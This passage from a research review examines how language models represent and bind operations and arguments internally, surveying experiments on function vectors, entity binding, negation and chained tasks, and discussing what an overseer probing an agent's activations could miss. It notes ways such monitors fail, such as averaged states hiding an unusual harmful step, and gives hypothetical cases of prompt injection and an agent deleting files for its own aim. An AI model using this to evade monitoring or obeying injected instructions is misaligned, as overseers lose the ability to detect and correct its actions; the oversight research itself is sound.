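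Tracking the processes separately loses no information if they are independent given the text the model has seen. Otherwise, it loses the dependencies between them. Suppose a garbled instruction is equally likely to mean "archive the report" or "delete the draft". Tracked separately, the operation is equally likely to be archive or delete, and the file is equally likely to be the report or the draft. These probabilities would be the same if the two possible meanings were "archive the draft" and "delete the report", so separate tracking can't distinguish the two cases. This is the binding problem again, applied to uncertainty. Shai and colleagues also found that when the hidden processes were dependent, the models first learned the separate representation and only later added dimensions to recover the lost information.

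Real training data come from many sources, and *The geometry of nonergodic composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai) studies this case theoretically. If several sources share a mechanism, as programs in Java and Rust may share an algorithm, a model can use fewer dimensions by representing the mechanism once. For example, if 20 sources share a mechanism that needs 10 dimensions, and each source needs 5 more of its own, representing the mechanism separately for each source would take 20 × (10 + 5) = 300 dimensions, while representing it once would take 10 + 20 × 5 = 110.

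### Taking away the description

In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on models that write code. They describe a programming task by its function (what the program computes, such as the sum of a number's digits), its programming language, and its strategy (either a loop or recursion, where a function calls itself). They hypothesize that the model's state is roughly a sum of three vectors, one each for function, language and strategy, as in the additive code introduced earlier.

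They first needed to find where to look for that state. Every prompt began with a description of the task and ended with the same formatting instruction, which they call the suffix. They let the model process the whole prompt, then blocked its attention to the description while it wrote the program. Any information about the task that the model could still use had to come from keys and values saved at the suffix before the description was blocked.

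Christensen and colleagues screened 26 instruction-tuned models on 310 tasks, made up of 31 problems in each of 10 programming languages. A program passed only if it gave the right output on six test inputs. The best coding models kept a substantial part of their performance without access to the description, but most of the weaker ones did not. They compare the state that survives without the description to compiled code. Base models did worse than their instruction-tuned versions, so post-training may strengthen this state, although the two kinds of model also needed different prompts.

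The main experiments used the three models that did best in the screen: Gemma-4-31B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B from Google, and Qwen3.6-27B from Alibaba. They also included RWKV7-13.3B, a recurrent network with a fixed-size state, and Pythia-6.9b, a control with little training on code.

### Moving, supplying and combining parts

To build an edit that changes a digit sum into a digit product in Java, Christensen and colleagues left Java out. In each other language they subtracted the average suffix state for the sum from the average state for the product, and then averaged the differences:

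Δ = mean over other languages λ of [*Z*(product, λ) − *Z*(sum, λ)]

If the state is additive, the language's contribution cancels in every difference, leaving only the change of function. Adding Δ to the state for a Java prompt therefore tests a held-out combination by intervention, because Δ was computed without any Java prompts. They used such edits in three ways.

| Test | What the prompt asks for | Edit | Intended result |
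|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Digit sum in Java | Sum to product | Digit product in Java |
| Installation | Java, with no function named | No function to product | Digit product in Java |
| Composition | Neither a function nor a language | Function edit plus language edit | Digit product in Java |

Composition is the most demanding of these because the function edit comes from prompts in other languages, the language edit comes from prompts for other functions, and the model has never received the combination in any form during the experiment.

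All three tests worked in the three selected transformers and in RWKV, and none worked in Pythia. Edits of function and language from other contexts generally had most of the effect of edits from the same context, and combining a function with a language remained reliable. Combining function, language and strategy was much less reliable. Some decline is expected, since three independent edits that each work 90% of the time would all work together only 73% of the time. But strategy also depended on the language, contrary to the additive model.

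These results show that the parts recur across contexts and control the output, which most of the evidence from brains could not test together. But the range of contexts was narrow. The main tests used only four functions, which computed the sum of a number's digits, their product, the sum of their squares, and how many of them are even. All four go through the digits and accumulate a result, so changing one into another alters only a small piece of the program. Christensen and colleagues also chose them because the models could solve them without the description. Because the models default to Python, it was never the target, which left nine languages and 36 trials for each test of function or language.

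### Labels, programs and Haskell-flavoured Java

The prompts that supplied an edit used the same wording as the prompts that received it, so an edit from "sum" to "product" might reproduce the effect of changing one word in a familiar sentence without changing any abstract representation of the computation. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the shared wording probably raised their success rates, and they repeated the tests with paraphrases. The edits still mostly worked, but less often, especially when they were taken from the same context as the recipient. Averaging over several phrasings seemed to help. The state evidently depends partly on wording.

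In a second experiment, the prompt showed a program in one language and told the model to write the same function, without describing what it computed. The researchers moved the suffix state into a prompt that asked for a different language and had no example. They used four functions, two of them made up arbitrarily, with 90 pairs of languages for each. They attempted the transfer only for pairs where the model could write the function from the suffix state with the example hidden. RWKV has no attention to block, so it only had to write the function correctly. The last column counts every excluded pair as a failure.

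| Model | Pairs eligible, of 360 | Successful transfers | Share of eligible pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 282 | 263 | 93% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 260 | 248 | 95% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 177 | 173 | 98% | 48% |
| RWKV7-13.3B | 307 | 307 | 100% | 85% |

When a usable state exists, it nearly always works in another language. But Qwen formed one in only about half the cases, and the 98% covers only those cases.

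The transferred state wasn't a copy of the example's text, at least in the three transformers. When they could see an example in the target language, they reproduced it word for word in 114 of 120 trials. When they wrote from the suffix state alone, they reproduced it in only 1 of 120, though 79 of the 120 programs were correct. RWKV still repeated the example in 35 of 40 trials, so its success may depend more on memory for the text.

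Averaging states across examples can remove the detail that distinguishes one task from another. One of the invented functions, "kanex", adds one to each digit before summing, so that 23 gives 7 instead of 5. States from single examples usually made Gemma-4-31B write kanex correctly, but their average made it write an ordinary digit sum in all ten languages. An overseer who read that average would have identified the nearest familiar task and missed the unusual step, which in a harmful instruction could be the harmful part.

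Strategy shows how one part can carry traces of another. Christensen and colleagues took an edit for "use a loop" from Haskell, a language that has no conventional loops, and added it to a Java prompt. Gemma produced valid Java, but it processed the digits as a stream and combined them in one expression, as a Haskell programmer might, where the same request in words gave a conventional loop. In another case, the Haskell edit for a loop led to a Java function that called itself. The researchers describe these programs as Haskell-flavoured and add a correction to their model:

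*Z*_strategy ≈ *Z*(strategy) + δ(strategy, language)

The second term is a conjunctive component, and it also explains why strategy edits worked better when they came from the recipient's own context. What counts as a loop differs between languages, so an entirely separate representation of strategy might not be useful to the model.

### An operation applied to a function

Function, language and strategy are three attributes of one program, and none of them is an operation applied to another, as deleting is applied to a file. A less prominent experiment by Christensen and colleagues comes closer to this structure. They applied changes such as "double the result" or "square the result" to five base functions, including the sum, the product and the maximum of a number's digits. The change is the operation and the base function is its argument.

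They estimated each change from prompts that differed from the test prompt in base function, programming language and wording. For example, the edit for doubling a product might come from prompts about sums and maxima in other languages. This is the strictest held-out test in the paper, and it had the lowest success rates: 111 of 160 trials in RWKV (69%), 88 in Qwen (55%), 71 in the smaller Gemma (44%) and 48 in the larger one (30%). Random edits and edits for the wrong change never produced the intended function, so even 30% is well above chance.

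Of RWKV's 49 failures, 48 visibly contained the intended change but applied it incorrectly, so the operation was present but not properly bound to its argument. Christensen and colleagues suggest that success depends on where in the program a change belongs and how the model keeps track of that. With squaring, the position can change the result. For the digits of 23, squaring the sum gives 25, while summing the squares gives 13. With a product, both orders give 36, and the order doesn't affect a maximum or minimum either. For three of the five base functions, a program could therefore square at the wrong point and still pass every test.

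The additive model also holds only locally. In Gemma-4-31B, a squaring edit taken from the sum worked on the product and the maximum, but only at intermediate strengths. When the researchers moved the state gradually from one function to another, the output switched abruptly, and more of the programs near the switch were invalid. Neither result would be expected if functions were points in a space where the same step always had the same effect.

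### When the parts are somewhere else

Christensen and colleagues built a small artificial version of the problem to test whether prediction alone could produce reusable parts. Each training sequence combined one of three functions, which set the pattern of a string of symbols, with one of eight languages, which set the tokens used to write the symbols. A run of blank tokens stood in for the suffix. They trained one kind of transformer whose layers could attend only to the current position and the seven before it, and another that could attend to the whole sequence.

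Both models predicted the next token almost as well as the data allowed, but the windowed model passed the composition test 99% of the time and the model with full attention passed 9% of the time. The second model's failure does not show that it had learned a conjunctive code, because with its description hidden it also failed when the original prompt had named the right task. It passed only 8% of the time in that case, and its estimated belief in the correct function was one in three, which is chance. It had stored nothing useful at the blanks, presumably because it could still attend to the description. The windowed model had to carry the information forward before the description left its window. The window was not the only difference between the models, since the windowed model had eight layers and the other had four.

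The same consideration applies to the screen of 26 models. The models that did best without the description mix full attention with local or recurrent mechanisms, which also force a model to carry information forward. They may have done well partly because of this design as well as their skill at coding.

An overseer who finds no separate parts at the suffix cannot conclude that the model lacks them. The suffix edits that had worked in the selected models largely failed in Mistral-Small-3.2, an ordinary language model. They could not override the task description when it was visible. They worked somewhat more often when it was hidden, but the model then became much worse at writing code at all. Mistral's representation of the task might still be just as compositional as Gemma's, but located in the description's own positions, in the tokens the model has already written, or across several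 places.

Even in Gemma-4-31B, the suffix holds only some of what the user asked for. Christensen and colleagues added up to ten further instructions to a request for a digit sum, such as which variable names to use or whether to include comments. As they added more, the model needed a longer suffix to retain them, and instructions with little bearing on the computation were the most likely to be missing. When the description was visible, the model followed all of the instructions, so it must have read the missing ones from the description.

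## How several operations and arguments are joined into one task

Ordinary instructions rarely contain just one operation and one argument. Telling an agent to email the author of the report chains two operations, telling it to summarise the draft in under a hundred words restricts one, and telling it not to delete the draft negates one. A model could represent the parts of such an instruction separately but the joint task as a single pattern, so each way of joining parts needs its own evidence.

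### Two ways to compute a chain

To email a report's author, an agent has to find out who wrote the report and then look up that person's address. This can be written as *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *x* is the report, *f* finds the author and *g* finds the address. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, asked whether a model computes the intermediate result *f*(*x*) on the way to the final answer. They used 18 tasks, such as giving the Spanish translation of a word's antonym or the birth year of a film's director. Each prompt had ten examples that showed only inputs and final answers.

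Models that could do both steps separately could not always chain them. When Llama 3 3B could do each step alone, it still failed the combined task in 20–100% of cases, depending on the task. On four representative tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, but it did not improve between the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which reasons before answering. These rates are dated, because all these models are well behind today's best.

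For the chains that Llama 3 3B got right, Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to see how highly the intermediate result ranked among possible tokens in each layer. In the antonym task, the English antonym rose in rank before the Spanish word did. In the film task, the director's name never appeared, although the model gave the correct year. In 82% of examples, the intermediate result either ranked first or second in some layer or never rose above about tenth place. Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that models have two mechanisms, a compositional one that computes *f*(*x*) and a direct one that leaves no detectable trace of it. Which mechanism the model used for a task had little to do with its accuracy.

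The geometry of the model's vocabulary predicted the mechanism much better. Let *E* be an input token's embedding and *U* the vector that the model's final step compares with the residual stream to score an output token. For each task, the researchers looked for one fixed vector *t* that would take any input to its final answer:

*U*(*g*(*f*(*x*))) ≈ *E*(*x*) + *t*

Where such a shift fits well, the model can in principle go straight from question to answer. The better the shift fitted a task, the weaker the trace of the intermediate result, and the fit accounted for 65% of the variation in that trace across tasks. Figures for four other models were similar. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model uses a single operation for whatever pretraining has taught it to represent well, and chains steps for everything else. On this view, "birth year of the director" could be one operation for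 the model even though it is two in English.

The measure may overstate the fit for some tasks, though, because it used only the first token of each answer. Birth years nearly all begin with the same digits, so a shift towards years in general would score well without distinguishing one director from another. The correlation also fell to 30% when the researchers used a different decoding method to read the intermediate results.

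A missing trace does not prove that the intermediate result is absent, since the model could hold it in a form that neither method reads. An intervention partly addresses this concern. The researchers copied the activation in which the antonym was most readable from a prompt asking for the antonym in German into a prompt asking for a different word's antonym in Spanish. This raised the score of the Spanish word for the copied antonym, which neither prompt asked for, so the activation carried the antonym in a form the Spanish step could use. The German word's score rose about as much, so the activation evidently also carried something of the second operation or its result. Effects were smaller in tasks about products and companies, and in arithmetic the copy seemed to transfer only the finished answer.

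Khandelwal and Pavlick left the two steps out of these prompts to avoid encouraging the compositional mechanism. An instruction that names both operations might produce this mechanism more often. Even so, an overseer who expects to read the author's name before the agent looks up the address could fail to find it and wrongly conclude that the agent had skipped a step.

### Steps at different depths

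When a model does use both steps, it seems to carry them out in order as activations pass through its layers. The evidence comes from *Internal Chain-of-Thought* by Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that found the lexical task heads. They tested 15 two-step tasks on four models with three to eight billion parameters. One task was to give a word's antonym and capitalize it, so "fast" should become "Slow".

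They first blocked the model's attention to the examples from a chosen layer onwards. The model could not learn the task if the block began early, and it had already learned the task if the block began late. When the block began between these points, the model often gave the answer to only one step, such as "slow", apparently because it had picked up the antonym rule from the examples but not yet the capitalization rule.

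To test whether the steps have separate representations, they averaged the activations at the last token of the two-step prompts and inserted the average into prompts for a single step, without examples. They scored the result as

strength = (accuracy with insertion − accuracy without) / (accuracy with examples − accuracy without)

so that 1 means the insertion worked as well as examples of that step. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

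| First step, then second step | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym, then capitalise | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Capital city, then lower case | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Antonym, then Spanish | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Last item in a list, then capital city | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Adjective in a list, then antonym | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Last item in a list, then first letter | 0.29 | 1.01 |

Yang and colleagues take the average of 0.66 as evidence of transferable vectors for the steps. But in every task, one step transfers almost perfectly and the other poorly. The high scores in the last three rows are also ambiguous. The prompts for the second step gave the model a single word, and the last item of a one-item list is that item, so a state that represented the whole task as one indivisible pattern would have produced the same answers.

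The first three rows are more informative. A state that always performed both steps would have turned "fast" into "Slow" or a Spanish word, which would be wrong for the antonym task. The first step can evidently run without the second. The second step recovers less than half of its normal performance without the first, so it may depend on the first step's result. Yang and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each step, so the scores don't show that one activation holds both steps.

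The logit lens showed a similar pattern during execution, with the intermediate answer peaking in the middle layers before the final answer overtook it. For tasks about capital letters, this is weak evidence, since "slow" might rank highly only because it resembles "Slow". The researchers acknowledge that they chose steps of clearly different kinds, which probably made the order easier to see.

Another experiment used 69 realistic prompts that combined a task with constraints on the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had access to the task at every layer, but to the constraints only before a chosen layer. Another model then scored how well the answer met each constraint. Compliance with format constraints, such as a request for JSON, rose sharply when the constraints stayed available through layers 17 to 20. Compliance with constraints on tone or on what to include rose gradually. The model therefore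 takes in different constraints at different depths, and a probe at one layer could find the task but miss a constraint on it. The experiment doesn't show that each constraint has its own reusable representation.

### When examples of the parts interfere

*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that seeing examples of individual operations made most of 12 models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, worse at combining those operations. A model that builds joint tasks from parts ought to benefit from such examples. The prompts mixed examples of each operation with examples of the combination. They gave familiar operations unfamiliar symbols, so that an asterisk before two words meant "replace each with its opposite" and a hash sign after them meant "swap them". The query "\* Rich Humble #" called for both operations, and the right answer was "Proud Poor".

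More examples of the combined task improved accuracy, but more examples of the single operations usually lowered it. Raising the number of examples of each single operation from 2 to 30 cut Llama 13B's average accuracy by 7.5%. As examples of taking opposites became more common, the models more often took opposites without swapping. They seemed to match the query to one kind of example and perform only that task. They matched largely by symbol, since single-operation examples had little effect once the researchers gave the combined task different symbols.

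Showing the intermediate result in the combined examples did not fix this. Given "\* Grow Respect #", a model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect" as its first step. It could perform both operations, but in the second step, which only required swapping the words, it also took their opposites again and ended with "Respect Grow".

Liu and colleagues therefore labelled the steps. They rewrote each single-operation example as a three-line record of the combined task, with question marks in the line it did not cover. This showed, for example, that swapping belonged to the second step. With 30 examples of each operation and 2 of the combination, this format gave the best accuracy for 10 of the 12 models. Mixtral 8x7B's accuracy rose from 71% with plain examples to 88% with the labelled format.

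They also give a mathematical reason why such labels should help. Suppose a task has *T* steps and each step could be any of *H* operations. A learner that treats the whole chain as one unknown must choose among *H*ᵀ possibilities, and the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to *T* ln *H*. If the learner knows which step each example belongs to, it can identify the steps separately, and the number of examples it needs grows with ln *H* + ln *T*. For 20 operations and five steps, these quantities are about 15 and 4.6. The saving depends on knowing where each part goes, which is a kind of binding between operations and steps.

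The researchers did not test the most capable models of the time, and the arbitrary symbols made the task harder than following an instruction in English. The failures still show that a model can have all the parts of a task without joining them into one task.

### Shared machinery for related operations

If operations consist of reusable parts, related operations should use some of the same components. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a network of 58 million weights on ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying, reversing, and swapping the first and last symbols, and on their combinations. They then searched for a circuit for each operation and compared the circuits. A circuit is a small set of components that can perform a task almost as well as the whole network, with the other components fixed at their average values.

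The circuits contained 13% to 39% of the network's activations. For most pairs of circuits, 20–30% of the components found in either circuit were in both. The highest figures were 46% for joining two strings in opposite orders and 42% for reversing and swapping. The 42% overlap is far above chance, since two random sets of the same sizes would share about 9% by this measure.

However, overlap between circuits did not reliably predict whether one could perform the other's task. The reversing circuit swapped with only 1% accuracy, and the swapping circuit reversed with 27% accuracy. Copying behaved more like a reusable part, since the circuit for repeating a string could also copy one with 90% accuracy. The copying circuit could not repeat strings.

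Mondorf and colleagues then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every component that belonged to either. Merging the circuits for repeating and reversing produced a new ability, which was to echo, or write a string and then its last symbol again:

| Circuit | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 90% | 6% | 86% | 12% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Both merged | 80% | 78% | 69% | 10% |

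They interpret this as a sign of some modularity. But echoing isn't a combination of the two operations, since repeating "abc" and then reversing it gives "cbacba", while echoing it gives "abcc". The merged circuit also almost lost the ability to reverse. The full network could already echo, and the researchers suggest that merging pushes activations towards an operation it has learned. So components can be shared and recombined without the meanings of the operations combining in the same way, at least in this very small network.

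The order in which models learn tasks also suggests that they may build combined tasks from simpler ones. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them through the pretraining of models with up to 13 billion weights. In 54 of 76 cases, a model reached a set accuracy on the combination no earlier than on its parts. It reached that accuracy on the combination before one of the parts in 19 cases and before both in 3. In these exceptions, the models may have learned the combination directly, or noise in the accuracy curves may have changed the apparent order.

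The same researchers predicted a combination's learning curve from tasks with similar function vectors. Using only simple tasks for the prediction raised the average error by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shape of the predicted curve lost much less accuracy, and in two models it became more accurate. Simple tasks therefore gave a fair idea of when a model would improve at a combination, but not of how good it would be. This suggests that combinations share something that their parts lack.

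### Negation

An overseer who detects operations and arguments separately will have the most trouble telling "delete the draft" from "do not delete the draft", because the two instructions share an operation and an argument but require opposite behaviour. Detectors for "delete" and "draft" should respond to both instructions, since a model presumably has to represent an action to avoid it.

Even with a detector for "not", the states for "delete the draft" and "do not delete the draft" would be close together. Suppose each part of an instruction contributes a vector of length one at right angles to the others. The cosine between these two states is then 2/√6, or about 0.82, while the cosine between "delete the draft" and "archive the draft" is 0.5. A monitor that compared whole states would therefore compute a higher similarity to the deletion order for the prohibition than for the harmless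 instruction to archive.

The overseer also has to know what the negation applies to, which linguists call its scope. "Archive the report but do not delete the draft" and "delete the draft but do not archive the report" contain the same operations, arguments and "not", and pair each operation with the same file. An overseer that could bind each operation to its argument would still confuse the two instructions unless it also bound the negation to the right operation.

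In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested these two pieces of information separately. They used sentences from online reviews, such as "I do not call customer service often". One task was to pick out the negating word, and the other was to identify its scope, here "call customer service often", in one of several formats. They extracted function vectors from prompts with ten examples and added them to prompts with no examples. They counted only sentences that the model got right when given examples.

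The vectors restored about 90% of performance in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B for finding the negating word, but between 0% and 50% for finding the scope. We may learn little about negation from the first result, because the only negating words in the data were "not", "no" and "n't", so a vector that made the model copy one of these would succeed. As Yanaka and Yamamoto point out, the second result may mean that the models don't represent scope well, or that a single vector is a poor way to trigger an answer of several words. The scope vectors also worked badly when the answer was only the last word of the scope, which is evidence against answer length being the only cause. But even with examples, the models got that format right only 25–33% of the time.

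Both models are small, and the study tested them on analysing negated sentences rather than obeying prohibitions. A model might reliably follow "do not delete the draft" and still be unable to mark the scope of "not" in a review. The study therefore leaves the internal difference between an order and a prohibition largely untested, though an overseer would need that distinction more than almost any other.

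### How models bind attributes to entities

Researchers understand binding best for statements about people and things. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA 30B short texts that placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds a matching label to the members of each pair. If *k* is the number of the pair, the activations are roughly

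*Z*(entity) = *f*(entity) + *b*(*k*)

*Z*(attribute) = *f′*(attribute) + *b′*(*k*)

so that Alice and France carry the first label, and Bob and Thailand the second. Asked about Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's label.

To test this, they estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over many texts, then used it to swap the labels on the countries without changing the countries themselves. The model then placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, and its accuracy, judged against the original text, fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the labels on the people had the same effect. Swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%, as expected if only the match between labels matters. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

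Labels from one task also partly worked in another. With three pairs, where guessing is right a third of the time, labels from a task about fruit gave 80% accuracy in the task about countries, and labels from one about coloured shapes gave 71%. Labels from short biographies gave only 47%. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism, so even this simple kind of binding works in more than one way.

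Smolensky's tensor products bind items by multiplying the vectors in each pair and adding the products together. The model instead adds a label to each item's vector and keeps the items at separate positions in the text. If an overseer averaged the activations over all positions, the binding would be lost, because the labels would add up to the same total however the items were paired. A monitor has to read the label at each item and check which labels match.

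*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) later revised the account of what the labels contain. It found a set of directions that encodes the order in which a text mentions things, and showed that changing activations along these directions changes the binding. This can be reconciled with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving an activation to another position has little effect, since a label meaning "second" would move with the activation.

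Order turns out to be unreliable in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights and found three mechanisms for retrieving a bound item. To separate them, they ran a model on two texts:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

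They saved the activation at the end of the second text, just before the model retrieved the answer, and copied it into the first. The model's new answer depends on what that activation uses to find the item:

| Mechanism | What the activation carries | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "the pair with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" itself | pie |

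In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" can't contain anything about the later word "tea", so the model needs some other way to get back to Tim when asked "Who loves tea?". The reflexive mechanism provides one. The researchers confirmed that the activation holds a pointer rather than the finished answer by copying one that pointed to "cod", which the first text never mentioned. The model did not answer "cod", but it did when they copied from the next layer, where retrieval had already happened.

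With 20 groups of items, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. Many of the other answers were items near the right position. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms then supplied a more precise signal. A formula that combined all three mechanisms matched the probabilities of a small Gemma model with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.5 from treating every item as equally likely.

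When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added about 10,000 tokens of filler text between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional information almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. If the same happens in an agent's long working context, the agent might confuse a file with its neighbour in a list, and a probe for the positional label might give the wrong pairing even when the agent retrieves the right one by another mechanism.

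### Whether operations are bound to their arguments in the same way

These binding experiments show how a model keeps track of who loves what, but none of them involved operations, such as deleting a particular file. The closest evidence comes from *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026), which studied a transformer with two encoder layers and two decoder layers. The prompts defined invented functions by example. If B means blue and D means pink, then "B S D = pink blue pink" defines S as a function that outputs its second argument, then its first, then its second again. The model had to apply S to new arguments, and it got 94% of unseen problems right.

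Tang and colleagues traced how the model did this. Attention heads first identified which argument slot each colour in the example came from. Other heads attached those slot numbers to the new arguments, and the last heads output the colours in slot order. The model thus bound arguments to a function by representing slots separately from their contents, and editing the activations changed its output predictably. But every function in the task only rearranged its arguments, and each question in the examples applied one function, so the model never had to determine which of two operations an argument belonged to.

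Feng and Steinhardt's experiment would transfer directly to an agent. A researcher could give the agent the instruction "archive the report and delete the draft", swap the labels on the two file names, and see whether it deletes the report. The labels transfer between unrelated tasks, which is a reason to expect this to work. But each file name comes straight after its operation, so the activation at "draft" could simply encode "draft, to be deleted". Swapping the labels would not change a conjunctive code like this.

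## The difference between a represented task and a pursued goal

An overseer who correctly reads a task from an agent's activations can't tell from that alone what the agent will do with it. Suppose the overseer could read the whole of "archive the report and delete the draft", including which operation goes with which file. The agent might still be about to refuse, or it might be summarising an email in which somebody else gave that order.

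### Four states of an instruction

An instruction is encoded if a probe can recover it from the activations. It is prepared if the system has put it into a form that would produce the behaviour once triggered, such as a function vector, which produces the behaviour when researchers add it to a new prompt. It controls action if changing it inside the system changes the action to match. For example, replacing "draft" with "report" in the system's representation of "delete the draft" would make the agent delete the report. A task serves a further aim if the system carries it out for the sake of something else and would drop it if it no longer helped.

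Four cases show how these states come apart.

| Case | Encoded | Prepared | Controls action | Serves a further aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user says "delete the draft" and the agent refuses | Yes | Possibly | No | Does not arise |
| An email that the agent is summarising says "delete the draft" | Yes | It should not be | No | Does not arise |
| The agent can repeat the instruction but leaves the draft alone | Yes | Unclear | No | Does not arise |
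| The agent deletes the draft to free disk space | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The refused instruction still affects the output, since the refusal is a response to it. Replacing "draft" with "report" inside the model might also change which file the refusal mentions. To establish control, an intervention therefore has to change which file the agent deletes, not just some other part of its output.

The instruction in the email may have exactly the same operation and argument as an order from the user. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an agent obeys such an instruction. Detectors for "delete" and "draft" would respond whether or not the agent had obeyed it.

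The agent that wants disk space is the hardest to recognise, because it deletes the draft just as an agent following an order would. The two behave differently only if circumstances change. If somebody else frees the space first, the agent that wants space leaves the draft alone, while the obedient agent still deletes it. Obedient actions usually serve a further aim too, such as doing what the user asked, so an overseer has to find out which aim a task serves.

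### Knowing a rule and not following it

Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied goal neglect, in which a person remembers an instruction but ignores it. *Binet's Error* describes a task that the psychologist John Duncan developed to measure it. Pairs of letters and digits flash up in quick succession. Participants have to report the letters on one side, ignore the digits and change sides when a certain cue appears. Strict tests ensure that participants understand and remember these rules, yet they often fail to act on them. Goal neglect is typical of patients with frontal lobe damage, but it also occurs in other people. Elisa, Balaguer-Ballester and Parris (2016), in *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample*, found more of it in adults who reported more symptoms of inattention.

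Whether people act on a rule seems to depend more on how many rules they are given than on how much they have to do at once. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, report that when rules are complex, some fail to control behaviour even though people can often still recall them, and that the load depends on the total complexity of the instructions. In *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, people missed more targets and their frontal and parietal regions responded more weakly in runs with four rules than in runs with two, although only one rule applied at a time.

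According to Duncan, as summarised in *Inattention and task switching performance*, a person assembles all the facts and instructions into a model of the task, whose components compete for limited capacity. So a neglected rule may be weak when it should apply, yet still be available when an experimenter asks about it afterwards. Neglect would then depend partly on how strong the rule is when it is needed, and testing memory for it at another time would give false reassurance.

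Brain imaging can be used to check whether the brain represents a rule while a person is using it. Ruge, Schäfer and colleagues (2019), in *Neural representation of newly instructed rule identities during early implementation trials*, showed 65 people either four or ten nouns, each paired with a finger, and then tested them on four of the nouns. In the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe, the fMRI pattern for a noun resembled the pattern at its next appearance more than it resembled the patterns for other nouns. A second experiment with 70 people included a condition in which the screen showed the correct response on every trial, so nobody had to remember the pairing. The effect almost vanished in that condition, which suggests that the patterns represented more than the noun or the finger alone.

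People made more errors after learning ten pairings than after learning four, but their patterns were no weaker. Ruge and colleagues suggest that the participants knew the rules but failed to apply them. In support, they note that accuracy was related to scores on a reasoning test but not to how many digits a person could hold in memory.

The scoring makes this interpretation less secure. After each noun's first appearance, Ruge and colleagues counted a response as correct if it matched the person's own previous response to that noun, regardless of the instruction. Someone who misremembered the finger for "bottle" and kept using the wrong one would be scored as correct from then on, and would presumably also produce a stable pattern. The result shows that stable patterns can survive when people respond less consistently, but not that those patterns contained the instructed rule.

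Psychologists often describe the step from knowing to doing as a change of format, from a declarative representation that lets a person state a rule to a procedural one that links the stimulus to the movement. *Initial learning in the brain* (Fregni, Wolfensteller and Ruge, 2024) describes an experiment in which people received the same instructions either to carry out later or only to recall. While people were reading the instructions, researchers could decode them from frontal and parietal regions in both conditions. During the delay afterwards, they could decode them only when people would have to act. People who only had to recall an instruction must still have stored it somehow, so a probe for the form used to prepare an action can miss an instruction that a person remembers.

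A prepared instruction can also affect behaviour without controlling it. Fregni and colleagues cite several studies in which rules that people had learned but never carried out made them worse at another task that called for conflicting responses. In their own experiment with 80 people, they decoded individual rules from motor cortex while participants were only watching the instructions.

*Implementation and recognition of novel negatively instructed stimulus-response rules* (Baumann and Ruge, 2025) describes electrical recordings from people following commands such as "not right". Their motor cortex first showed slight activity for the forbidden response, too weak to cause a movement, and then activity for the correct one. If language models do something similar, a detector for prepared actions could raise a false alarm about an agent while it was obeying "do not delete the draft".

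### Instructions that are outvoted

Robots provide the clearest example of an artificial network that encodes an instruction but does something else. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four robot policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policies had learned to pick up a particular object in each scene. The researchers then kept the scene the same but asked for another object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, the policies went for the old object in 86.5–98.3% of attempts and the requested one in at most 13.0%. Two of the policies behaved similarly on real robots.

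In the same two policies, linear probes identified the requested object almost perfectly. The probes read activations at the instruction's tokens, which include the object's name, so this result is weaker evidence than it sounds. However, the policies did not ignore language altogether. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, success at picking up the usual object fell from at least 98% to between 49% and 87%, depending on the policy.

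Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, asked whether the encoded instruction could be made to win. They studied world action models, robot policies that also learn to predict how a scene will change. For a scene with objects A and B, they ran the same image once with an instruction to pick up A and once with an instruction to pick up B. Each time, they subtracted the activation at B from the activation at A, which gave the differences Δ_A and Δ_B. The instruction's contribution is

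*I* = (Δ_A − Δ_B) / 2

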